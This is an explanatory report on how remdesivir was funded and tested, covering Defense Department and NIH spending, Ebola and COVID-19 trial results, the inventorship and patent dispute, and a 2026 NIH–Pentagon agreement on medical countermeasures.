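Overall, 18 of the 23 treated monkeys (78 percent) survived, though the result was statistically significant only at the middle dose. One monkey that died had probably not received its full dose. The researchers euthanized another, in the highest-dose group, because blood tests pointed to kidney failure.

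### How much of the money was DTRA's

GAO counted $39.7 million in Department of Defense funding for remdesivir research from 2014 through 2020 and listed three funded projects. JPM-MCS, in the table, was JPEO's medical project office.

| Period | Work | Office | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2015 to September 2016 | Tests against filoviruses in monkeys (project CB10291) | USAMRIID | $4.7 million |
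| May to October 2016 | Comparison of doses in monkeys infected with Ebola | JPM-MCS, with Gilead | $1.2 million |
| From August 2016 | Preclinical development for Ebola and other filoviruses | JPM-MCS, with Gilead | $33.8 million |

About 88 percent of the money, $35.0 million, went through JPEO. The last agreement provided for about $50 million, of which the department had committed $33.8 million by the end of 2020. The initial screening agreement between USAMRIID and Gilead included no federal funding.

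DTRA does not appear in this list. The firm evidence for its role comes from Warren and colleagues, who acknowledged that JSTO supported USAMRIID's studies "in part" under plan CB10218. USAMRIID (2016) also credited JSTO when it announced the results. Neither gave an amount.

It is unclear whether the $4.7 million USAMRIID project was DTRA's contribution. The project involved similar work at the same laboratory, and its number has the same format as JSTO's. DTRA also wrote in 2017 that remdesivir had moved from JSTO's research phase to JPEO, which fits the shift in funding during 2016. But the project numbers differ, and the dates do not match neatly. The team presented its first results in October 2015, only about two months after CB10291 began, so some of the work was probably already under way.

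DTRA may have paid for all, part or none of CB10291. It may also have spent money under CB10218 that GAO's total does not include. My best guess is that DTRA contributed in the low millions of dollars, but no published figure confirms it.

DTRA claimed more than this in a 2017 article, which announced that JSTO, USAMRIID and JPEO "have developed a promising antiviral drug therapy" and did not mention Gilead. By then Gilead had invented the compound, chosen it for testing and supplied it, and CDC had found its parent compound active against Ebola. The claim is misleading about where remdesivir came from, but it is reasonable if "developed" means helping to move a drug through testing, since USAMRIID ran the decisive monkey experiments and DTRA paid for part of them.

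The article also simplified the results. It reported "100 percent protection" for treatment starting on day 3 without mentioning the groups in which monkeys died. It also said the virus's RNA showed no genetic changes, but Warren and colleagues found several, none of which looked like resistance to the drug.

Other defense offices emphasized their own roles. A military news article on DVIDS called JPEO's medical office "the perfect place to start when telling the story of remdesivir." Hickman and colleagues, some of whom worked for that office, described remdesivir as emerging from an effort that JPEO began in 2016, although they also credited Gilead with inventing it. JPEO-CBRND's *DOD-Funded Drug Remdesivir Receives FDA Approval for COVID-19 Treatment* (2020) gives DTRA more credit, naming JSTO as another supporter from the early stages of research.

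Gilead told GAO that it had spent $215 million on remdesivir before 2020, of which $175 million went to research and development and $40 million to supplying the drug for trials and other uses. That is more than five times the defense total, which includes spending in 2020. If DTRA paid for all of CB10291, the $4.7 million would equal about 2 percent of Gilead's figure.

The comparison is rough because Gilead's figure is self-reported and covers work on other diseases as well as Ebola. Money is also a poor measure of what the government laboratories provided. CDC's remdesivir research cost $726,000 from 2013 through 2020, yet it produced the first sign that the parent compound worked against Ebola.

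JPEO's later money paid for work toward FDA approval under the Animal Rule. In a 2018 study funded by JPEO's medical office, USAMRIID recorded the course of Ebola in monkeys so that researchers would know when to start treatment and what to measure. According to USAMRIID, the study led the FDA to formally agree for the first time that an animal model could be used to support development of an Ebola drug candidate. Before Gilead could use that agreement, a large outbreak made it possible to test remdesivir in patients.

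### The PALM trial

The Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 caused 3,452 cases and 2,262 deaths, according to Hickman and colleagues. Gilead had already tested remdesivir's safety in healthy volunteers. NIH funded PALM, a trial of Ebola treatments.

The investigators randomly assigned patients to receive standard care plus one of four intravenous treatments: remdesivir; ZMapp; mAb114, a single antibody; or REGN-EB3, Regeneron's mixture of three antibodies. *The nucleoside antiviral prodrug remdesivir in treating COVID-19 and beyond* gives the adult dose of remdesivir as 200 milligrams on the first day, then 100 milligrams a day for 9 to 13 days.

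| Treatment | Deaths within 28 days |
|---|---|
| ZMapp | 49.7% |
| Remdesivir | 53.1% |
| mAb114 | 35.1% |
| REGN-EB3 | 33.5% |

Zumbrun and colleagues cite 34 percent for mAb114 and 35 percent for REGN-EB3, which looks like the same two results rounded and switched. Either way, both newer antibody treatments did much better than the two drugs DTRA had helped fund.

Late treatment does not fully explain remdesivir's poor result. Patients with less virus in their blood should have been the easiest to save, but Hickman and colleagues report that 69 percent of them survived with remdesivir, compared with about 90 percent with either of the newer antibody treatments.

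Every patient in PALM received one of the four drugs, so the trial could compare the drugs with each other but not with standard care alone. It therefore does not show that remdesivir or ZMapp was useless, and it is weak support for the statement by Zumbrun and colleagues that remdesivir "showed some clinical benefit." The death rate among all known patients in the outbreak, about 66 percent, is not a fair baseline because some of them never reached a treatment center. Death rates also vary greatly between trials. Among patients given ZMapp, the rate in PREVAIL II was less than half the rate in PALM.

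### Treatment after PALM

The FDA approved REGN-EB3, under the name Inmazeb, in October 2020 and mAb114, as Ebanga, two months later. Both approvals cover only the Ebola virus species that caused the West African epidemic and the 2018 outbreak. Remdesivir and Mapp's later antibodies may still be useful against Sudan, Bundibugyo and Marburg viruses, which the approvals do not cover.

Remdesivir has the advantage of breadth because it targets the polymerase, which differs less among filoviruses than the surface protein that antibodies recognize. *Emerging Strategies and Progress in the Medical Management of Marburg Virus Disease* describes an experiment in which 83 percent of monkeys infected with Marburg virus survived when they received an initial 10-milligram dose on day 4 or 5, followed by smaller daily doses. All the untreated animals died or had to be euthanized.

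Mapp developed MBP134, a pair of antibodies against several Ebola-related viruses, and MBP091, an antibody against Marburg. Combining remdesivir with antibodies may give doctors more time to start treatment. Zumbrun and colleagues cite experiments with Marburg and Sudan viruses in which the combination improved monkeys' survival even when treatment began as late as six days after infection. Doctors gave patients remdesivir and MBP091 during Rwanda's 2024 Marburg outbreak, but there was no randomized comparison to show how many lives the drugs saved.

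Remdesivir might also be used to clear virus that persists in survivors, particularly in the eyes and testes, where antibodies penetrate poorly. PREVAIL IV, an NIH-funded trial, compared remdesivir with a placebo in 38 male survivors in Liberia and Guinea. Zumbrun and colleagues report that the drug reduced the presence of Ebola RNA in semen. In their own monkey study, however, 3 of the 18 treated survivors still had traces of virus in an eye or the testes.

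## COVID-19, the patent dispute and the 2026 agreement with NIH (2020 to 2026)

Remdesivir was less effective than the newer antibodies in PALM, but because of the Ebola work, Gilead had a drug that doctors could test against COVID-19 almost immediately. The company had run its own first safety trials in people, then expanded them in 2016 and 2019 to cover more doses, formulations and treatment lengths. PALM and PREVAIL IV added safety data from patients and survivors, which GAO noted the FDA could review. NIH began a trial in hospitalized COVID-19 patients in February 2020.

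Gilead told GAO that the Ebola results were of limited use in judging whether remdesivir would work against COVID-19. Ebola spreads through body fluids and coronaviruses through respiratory droplets, and the two belong to very different virus families. Gilead had an interest in saying this, because it makes the government's Ebola research seem less important to a profitable product. The claim is still largely right, since anyone who had taken the PALM trial as a guide would have expected little from remdesivir in 2020.

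The case for trying remdesivir against a coronavirus came from other research. Gilead says its own studies found activity against the SARS virus in 2012 and the MERS virus in 2013. From 2014, NIH funded research at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and Vanderbilt University, where scientists collaborating with Gilead confirmed that remdesivir worked against known coronaviruses and showed that it could work against new ones. The University of North Carolina received the largest grant, about $5.9 million. NIAID's own virologists tested the drug in monkeys infected with coronaviruses.

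NIH spent $11.9 million on laboratory and animal studies of remdesivir through 2020, less than a third of what the Department of Defense spent. The NIH-funded studies made up most of the federal research directly relevant to COVID-19. USAMRIID tested remdesivir against the MERS virus but worked mainly on Ebola.

The military's Ebola spending also gave it early access to remdesivir. In March 2020, before the FDA had authorized the drug, the US Army Medical Materiel Development Activity signed a three-year agreement with Gilead to use it to treat defense personnel who had COVID-19. The agreement involved no federal funding. According to JPEO-CBRND's 2020 fact sheet, *JPM CBRN Medical's Development of Remdesivir*, the Army office built on JPEO's existing partnership with the company. The early access therefore came through JPEO's contracts, and DTRA's role was at most indirect.

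### Two trials, two readings

The first stage of NIH's Adaptive COVID-19 Treatment Trial (ACTT-1) compared remdesivir with a placebo. In their final report in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (2020), Beigel and colleagues found that patients given remdesivir recovered in a median of 10 days, and those given the placebo in 15. Recovery meant that a patient had gone home or no longer needed hospital care.

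The World Health Organization (WHO) ran a much larger trial, Solidarity, in more than 30 countries, with death in hospital as the main outcome. It published the final results in *The Lancet* in 2022. In the table, a ratio below 1 favors remdesivir.

| | ACTT-1 | Solidarity, final results |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the remdesivir comparison | 1,062 | 8,275 |
| Control group | Placebo | Usual care, no placebo |
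| Main outcome | Time to recovery | Death in hospital |
| Deaths with remdesivir | 11.4% by day 29 | 14.5% |
| Deaths without it | 15.2% by day 29 | 15.6% |
| Ratio of death rates (95% confidence interval) | 0.73 (0.52 to 1.03) | 0.91 (0.82 to 1.02) |

The two trials' death rates are compatible, because ACTT-1 was too small to measure an effect on deaths precisely and its confidence interval contains Solidarity's whole range. The disagreement was mostly about which outcome mattered. ACTT-1 was placebo-controlled, which made it a good way to measure recovery time. Solidarity was poorly suited to that because doctors knew who was getting the drug and might keep a patient in hospital to finish a course of infusions, but its size made it much better at detecting a modest effect on survival.

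On May 1, 2020, the FDA authorized emergency use of remdesivir, partly because of ACTT-1's early results. In October, Solidarity's interim results suggested that the drug had little or no effect on deaths. A week later, the FDA approved it for hospitalized patients aged 12 and over, relying on ACTT-1 and Gilead's own trials. In November, a WHO panel advised against using it in hospitalized patients.

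Solidarity's final results narrowed the disagreement. Among patients who needed oxygen but were not on a ventilator, 14.6 percent died with remdesivir and 16.3 percent without it. Among those already on ventilators, the figures were 42.1 and 38.6 percent, a difference that chance could explain. ACTT-1 had also found the clearest benefit in patients on low-flow oxygen. Results for subgroups can mislead, but this pattern appeared in both trials and makes biological sense, because a drug that stops a virus from copying itself should help most before the illness has done its worst damage.

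In September 2022, WHO conditionally recommended remdesivir for severe COVID-19 and conditionally advised against it for critical cases, such as patients on ventilators. By then, the FDA had extended its approval to people outside hospital who were at high risk of severe illness. In the trial behind that decision, 0.7 percent of patients given a three-day course were hospitalized, compared with 5.3 percent of those given a placebo. Remdesivir is a useful early treatment, with a small effect on deaths in hospital. It has proved much more useful against COVID-19 than in people with Ebola.

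### DTRA's own COVID-19 projects

In addition to its earlier funding of remdesivir, DTRA looked for COVID-19 treatments during the pandemic through DOMANE, a program to find approved medicines that doctors could repurpose against new threats. Its candidates included famotidine, a heartburn drug, and celecoxib, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, but neither became a standard treatment for the disease. BARDA awarded the best-known federal contract for famotidine, worth about $21 million, to Alchem Laboratories in April 2020.

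Rapid Analysis of Threat Exposure (RATE) was intended to alert people to an infection before they felt ill. DTRA worked on it with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, and the health technology company Philips. Conroy, Silva and colleagues described the results in *Real-time infection prediction with wearable physiological monitoring and AI* (2022). From June 2020 to April 2021, 9,381 defense personnel wore Garmin watches and Oura rings. A machine learning model used data from the devices to continually update a score for each person's risk of infection.

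The study included 491 positive cases. Risk scores rose an average of 2.3 days before the diagnostic test, and the model scored a respectable 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. But infections were rare, and wrongly flagging 10 percent of the study's roughly 599,000 person-days would have produced about 60,000 false alarms. A warning could reasonably prompt a test, but it would be weak grounds for taking someone off duty.

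DTRA could also draw on laboratories abroad that were already working when the pandemic began. Its threat reduction program, which grew out of efforts to secure former Soviet weapons, had helped partner countries detect dangerous pathogens. The program funded the Lugar Center in Tbilisi, which became central to Georgia's COVID-19 testing.

### Who invented remdesivir, and who paid for it

In June 2020, Gilead set the price of a five-day course at $2,340 for governments in developed countries, including US programs such as Medicaid, and $3,120 for private American insurers. Critics had already complained that taxpayers would pay twice, once for the research and again for the drug.

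GAO's figures support part of that complaint. Federal agencies spent $161.5 million on remdesivir from 2013 through 2020, about two thirds of it on human trials. Gilead said it spent $786 million on research and development, $571 million of it in 2020. By those figures, the government paid about 17 percent of the combined total.

The public share of remdesivir's funding looks much larger if it includes the basic science behind the drug. A paper by Cleary and colleagues, which GAO discusses, estimated that NIH spent $6.5 billion from 2000 through 2019 on research into drugs of remdesivir's type and the viral enzyme they attack. NIAID officials told GAO that this was a broad reading because the same research supported other drugs. The public paid for some of remdesivir's development, but it paid for most of it only if much of this shared research is counted toward the drug.

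In May 2020, James Krellenstein and Christopher Morten, writing for the campaign group PrEP4All and New York University School of Law, argued that the government appeared to co-own some remdesivir patents. They and others cited papers that CDC and USAMRIID scientists had written with Gilead scientists. Under US law, a co-owner can normally use a patent or license it to others without the other owner's consent, so co-ownership might have allowed the government to bring in another manufacturer.

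Writing a paper together does not make scientists co-inventors, however. A co-inventor must have contributed to the conception of the invention. The Army's medical research command reviewed the question in the spring of 2020 and concluded that USAMRIID's scientists had not. It gave GAO three reasons:

- Gilead had invented remdesivir and found that it worked against the hepatitis C virus before the collaboration began.
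- Gilead already held the rights to the compounds it supplied, and it told USAMRIID what to screen them for.
- USAMRIID used standard tests and did not invent new ones.

These reasons are sound for the compound itself but less conclusive for the use of remdesivir to treat Ebola. Gilead applied for a patent on that use while it was working with both CDC and USAMRIID. CDC probably had the government's best claim, because its scientists proposed the first Ebola test. However, they did not know the compound's identity when they proposed it, which makes it harder to argue that they conceived of the treatment. CDC never carried out an inventorship analysis, and officials told GAO in 2021 that it was unlikely to do so. GAO reported the agencies' explanations but did not decide the question itself.

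Winning that argument would have done little to lower the price. By December 2020, Gilead owned 16 US patents on remdesivir, six of them covering the structure of the drug and its parent compounds. Even if the government had held a patent on one use, another company would still have needed a license from Gilead to make the drug. Defense and NIH officials told GAO that such a patent would therefore have had little economic value. In 2015, Gilead had also begun patenting the treatment of coronavirus infections, a year before NIH scientists started their coronavirus work with the drug.

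GAO found that most agreements between the agencies and Gilead let the agencies seek patents on any inventions their research produced. The agencies and universities said the research produced none, and their scientists never filed the forms that begin a patent application. JPEO's largest agreement with Gilead was of a type that can fall outside the law giving the government a free license to use inventions it funds. This made no practical difference for remdesivir because there was no new invention to license, but it could matter a lot for a future drug that a company invents with defense money.

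### The 2026 agreement between NIH and the Pentagon

In 2026 a new dispute began over which part of the government should pay for medical countermeasures. According to Edwards (2026), in *DOW, NIH Sign Agreement on Medical Countermeasures*, NIH and the Department of Defense, by then calling itself the Department of War, signed an agreement in early August that lets NIH pay the department to develop them. Neither agency announced it. Representative Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, made the agreement public on September 3, and the department then released the text.

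The agreement covers treatments, diagnostic tests and protective equipment against pandemic influenza, emerging infections, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It does not list vaccines, although a clause allowing "other medical countermeasures" may leave room for them. NIH's *Interagency Agreement* (2026) sets out how the money would move:

1. NIH and the office of Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defense, work out what they want to buy. NIH estimates the cost on a standard government form.
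2. NIH places an order on a second form, which transfers the money before anyone awards a contract.
3. An official called the Joint Project Manager, working under the direction of Kadlec's office, makes the purchase. Kadlec's office can use contracts, grants or other agreements.
4. NIH receives the project's technical and business documents and supplies a team to help oversee the work.

NIH can also pay for the defense staff who manage its orders. The two sides must agree on a joint research agenda, but NIH has the final word on requirements for civilian products, and Kadlec's office has it for military products. The agreement runs until September 30, 2036, and either side can end it with 180 days' notice.

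Signing the 2026 agreement did not move any money, and its text sets neither a total nor a limit, so estimates of its importance vary widely. In House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Defense Officials Attempt to Raid NIH Funds* (2026), DeLauro said the agreement could give the Pentagon access to billions of dollars and called for ending it immediately. She argued that Congress had provided the money for research on diseases such as HIV, malaria and tuberculosis, and already funded military countermeasures separately. Senator Patty Murray, vice chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, also demanded an end to the agreement. *Senator Murray on Pentagon Efforts to Rob NIH Funding*, a release from her office, objected that a substantial part of NIAID's budget could go to Pentagon priorities without the usual review by Congress.

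DeLauro linked the agreement to the cost of the war with Iran. NOTUS's *House Democrat Says the Pentagon Sought NIH Funds for Defense Use* reported that the Pentagon was waiting for Congress to approve $95 billion in extra spending, and that the Navy alone was short by $6 billion to $8 billion. But the agreement's text does not allow NIH's money to pay for munitions or deployments. The more realistic worry is that NIH's money would replace defense money for countermeasures, and the Pentagon could then ask to spend that defense money elsewhere.

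NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, denied that the agreement diverts money from research. CIDRAP's *Lawmakers criticize deal that would send NIH funds to Department of Defense* reported him as saying that NIAID would lead the work and that all of it would be "100% aligned with our public health mission." An administration spokesperson quoted by Common Dreams said the deal would help agencies respond together to emergencies such as the recent Ebola outbreak. The outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo had reached 6,686 confirmed cases and 3,226 deaths when CIDRAP reported on it.

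There is a reasonable case for an arrangement like this, since NIH is good at early research and the defense program has experience in turning promising compounds into products, as it tried to do with remdesivir for Ebola. However, BARDA already does that job for civilian drugs. Al Mauroni, a writer on weapons of mass destruction, similarly argued in *USANCA's Fever Dream to Manage Biodefense* (2026) that the new agreement seemed unnecessary except as a way to move NIH's money, because the two departments already had an agreement to collaborate on countermeasures.

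The agreement is also hard to reconcile with NIH's other plans. Earlier in 2026, CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website* reported that NIAID was likely to give biodefense and pandemic preparedness a lower priority. If NIH is doing less of this research itself, it needs to explain why it should pay the military to do more.

Cole Donovan, an advocate for science funding who used to draft government agreements, offered the most detailed criticism. In *Inside the DoW's Raid on NIH Funds* (2026), he pointed out that the agreement refers to NIH as a whole, not only NIAID, and that the government had not released any order forms. Without those forms, outsiders cannot tell what NIH is buying or with which funds. Both points are correct and are the main reasons for concern.

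His other claims are weaker. Donovan calculated that, at the extreme, almost half a trillion dollars could move over ten years, but that would take nearly the whole NIH budget every year. He also called the arrangement unconstitutional because Congress had not given the money to the Pentagon, but the Economy Act, which both agencies cite, lets one agency pay another for goods and services. The legality of each order would depend on whether it serves NIH's own purposes, and the agreement requires NIH to ensure that its orders fit its legal authority. Nobody outside the government can check whether they do until the orders are public.

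The agreement doesn't mention DTRA or JSTO, and it gives JSTO no money of its own. Mauroni wrote that the money would pass through the Capability Program Executive for CBRN Defense, apparently the new name for JPEO. Kadlec's office could presumably still bring JSTO into a project, since the agreement also mentions basic research.

Even modest transfers could change the balance between the two sides. According to NIAID, its 2026 budget was about $6.5 billion, and the administration has proposed cutting it to $4.75 billion in 2027. HigherGov's *Chemical and Biological Defense Program* lists a 2026 request of $36.6 million for the defense program's basic research. One percent of NIAID's 2026 budget would be about $65 million, nearly twice that request. The request differs from JSTO's medical budget because it includes work in the physical sciences and leaves out later stages of research.
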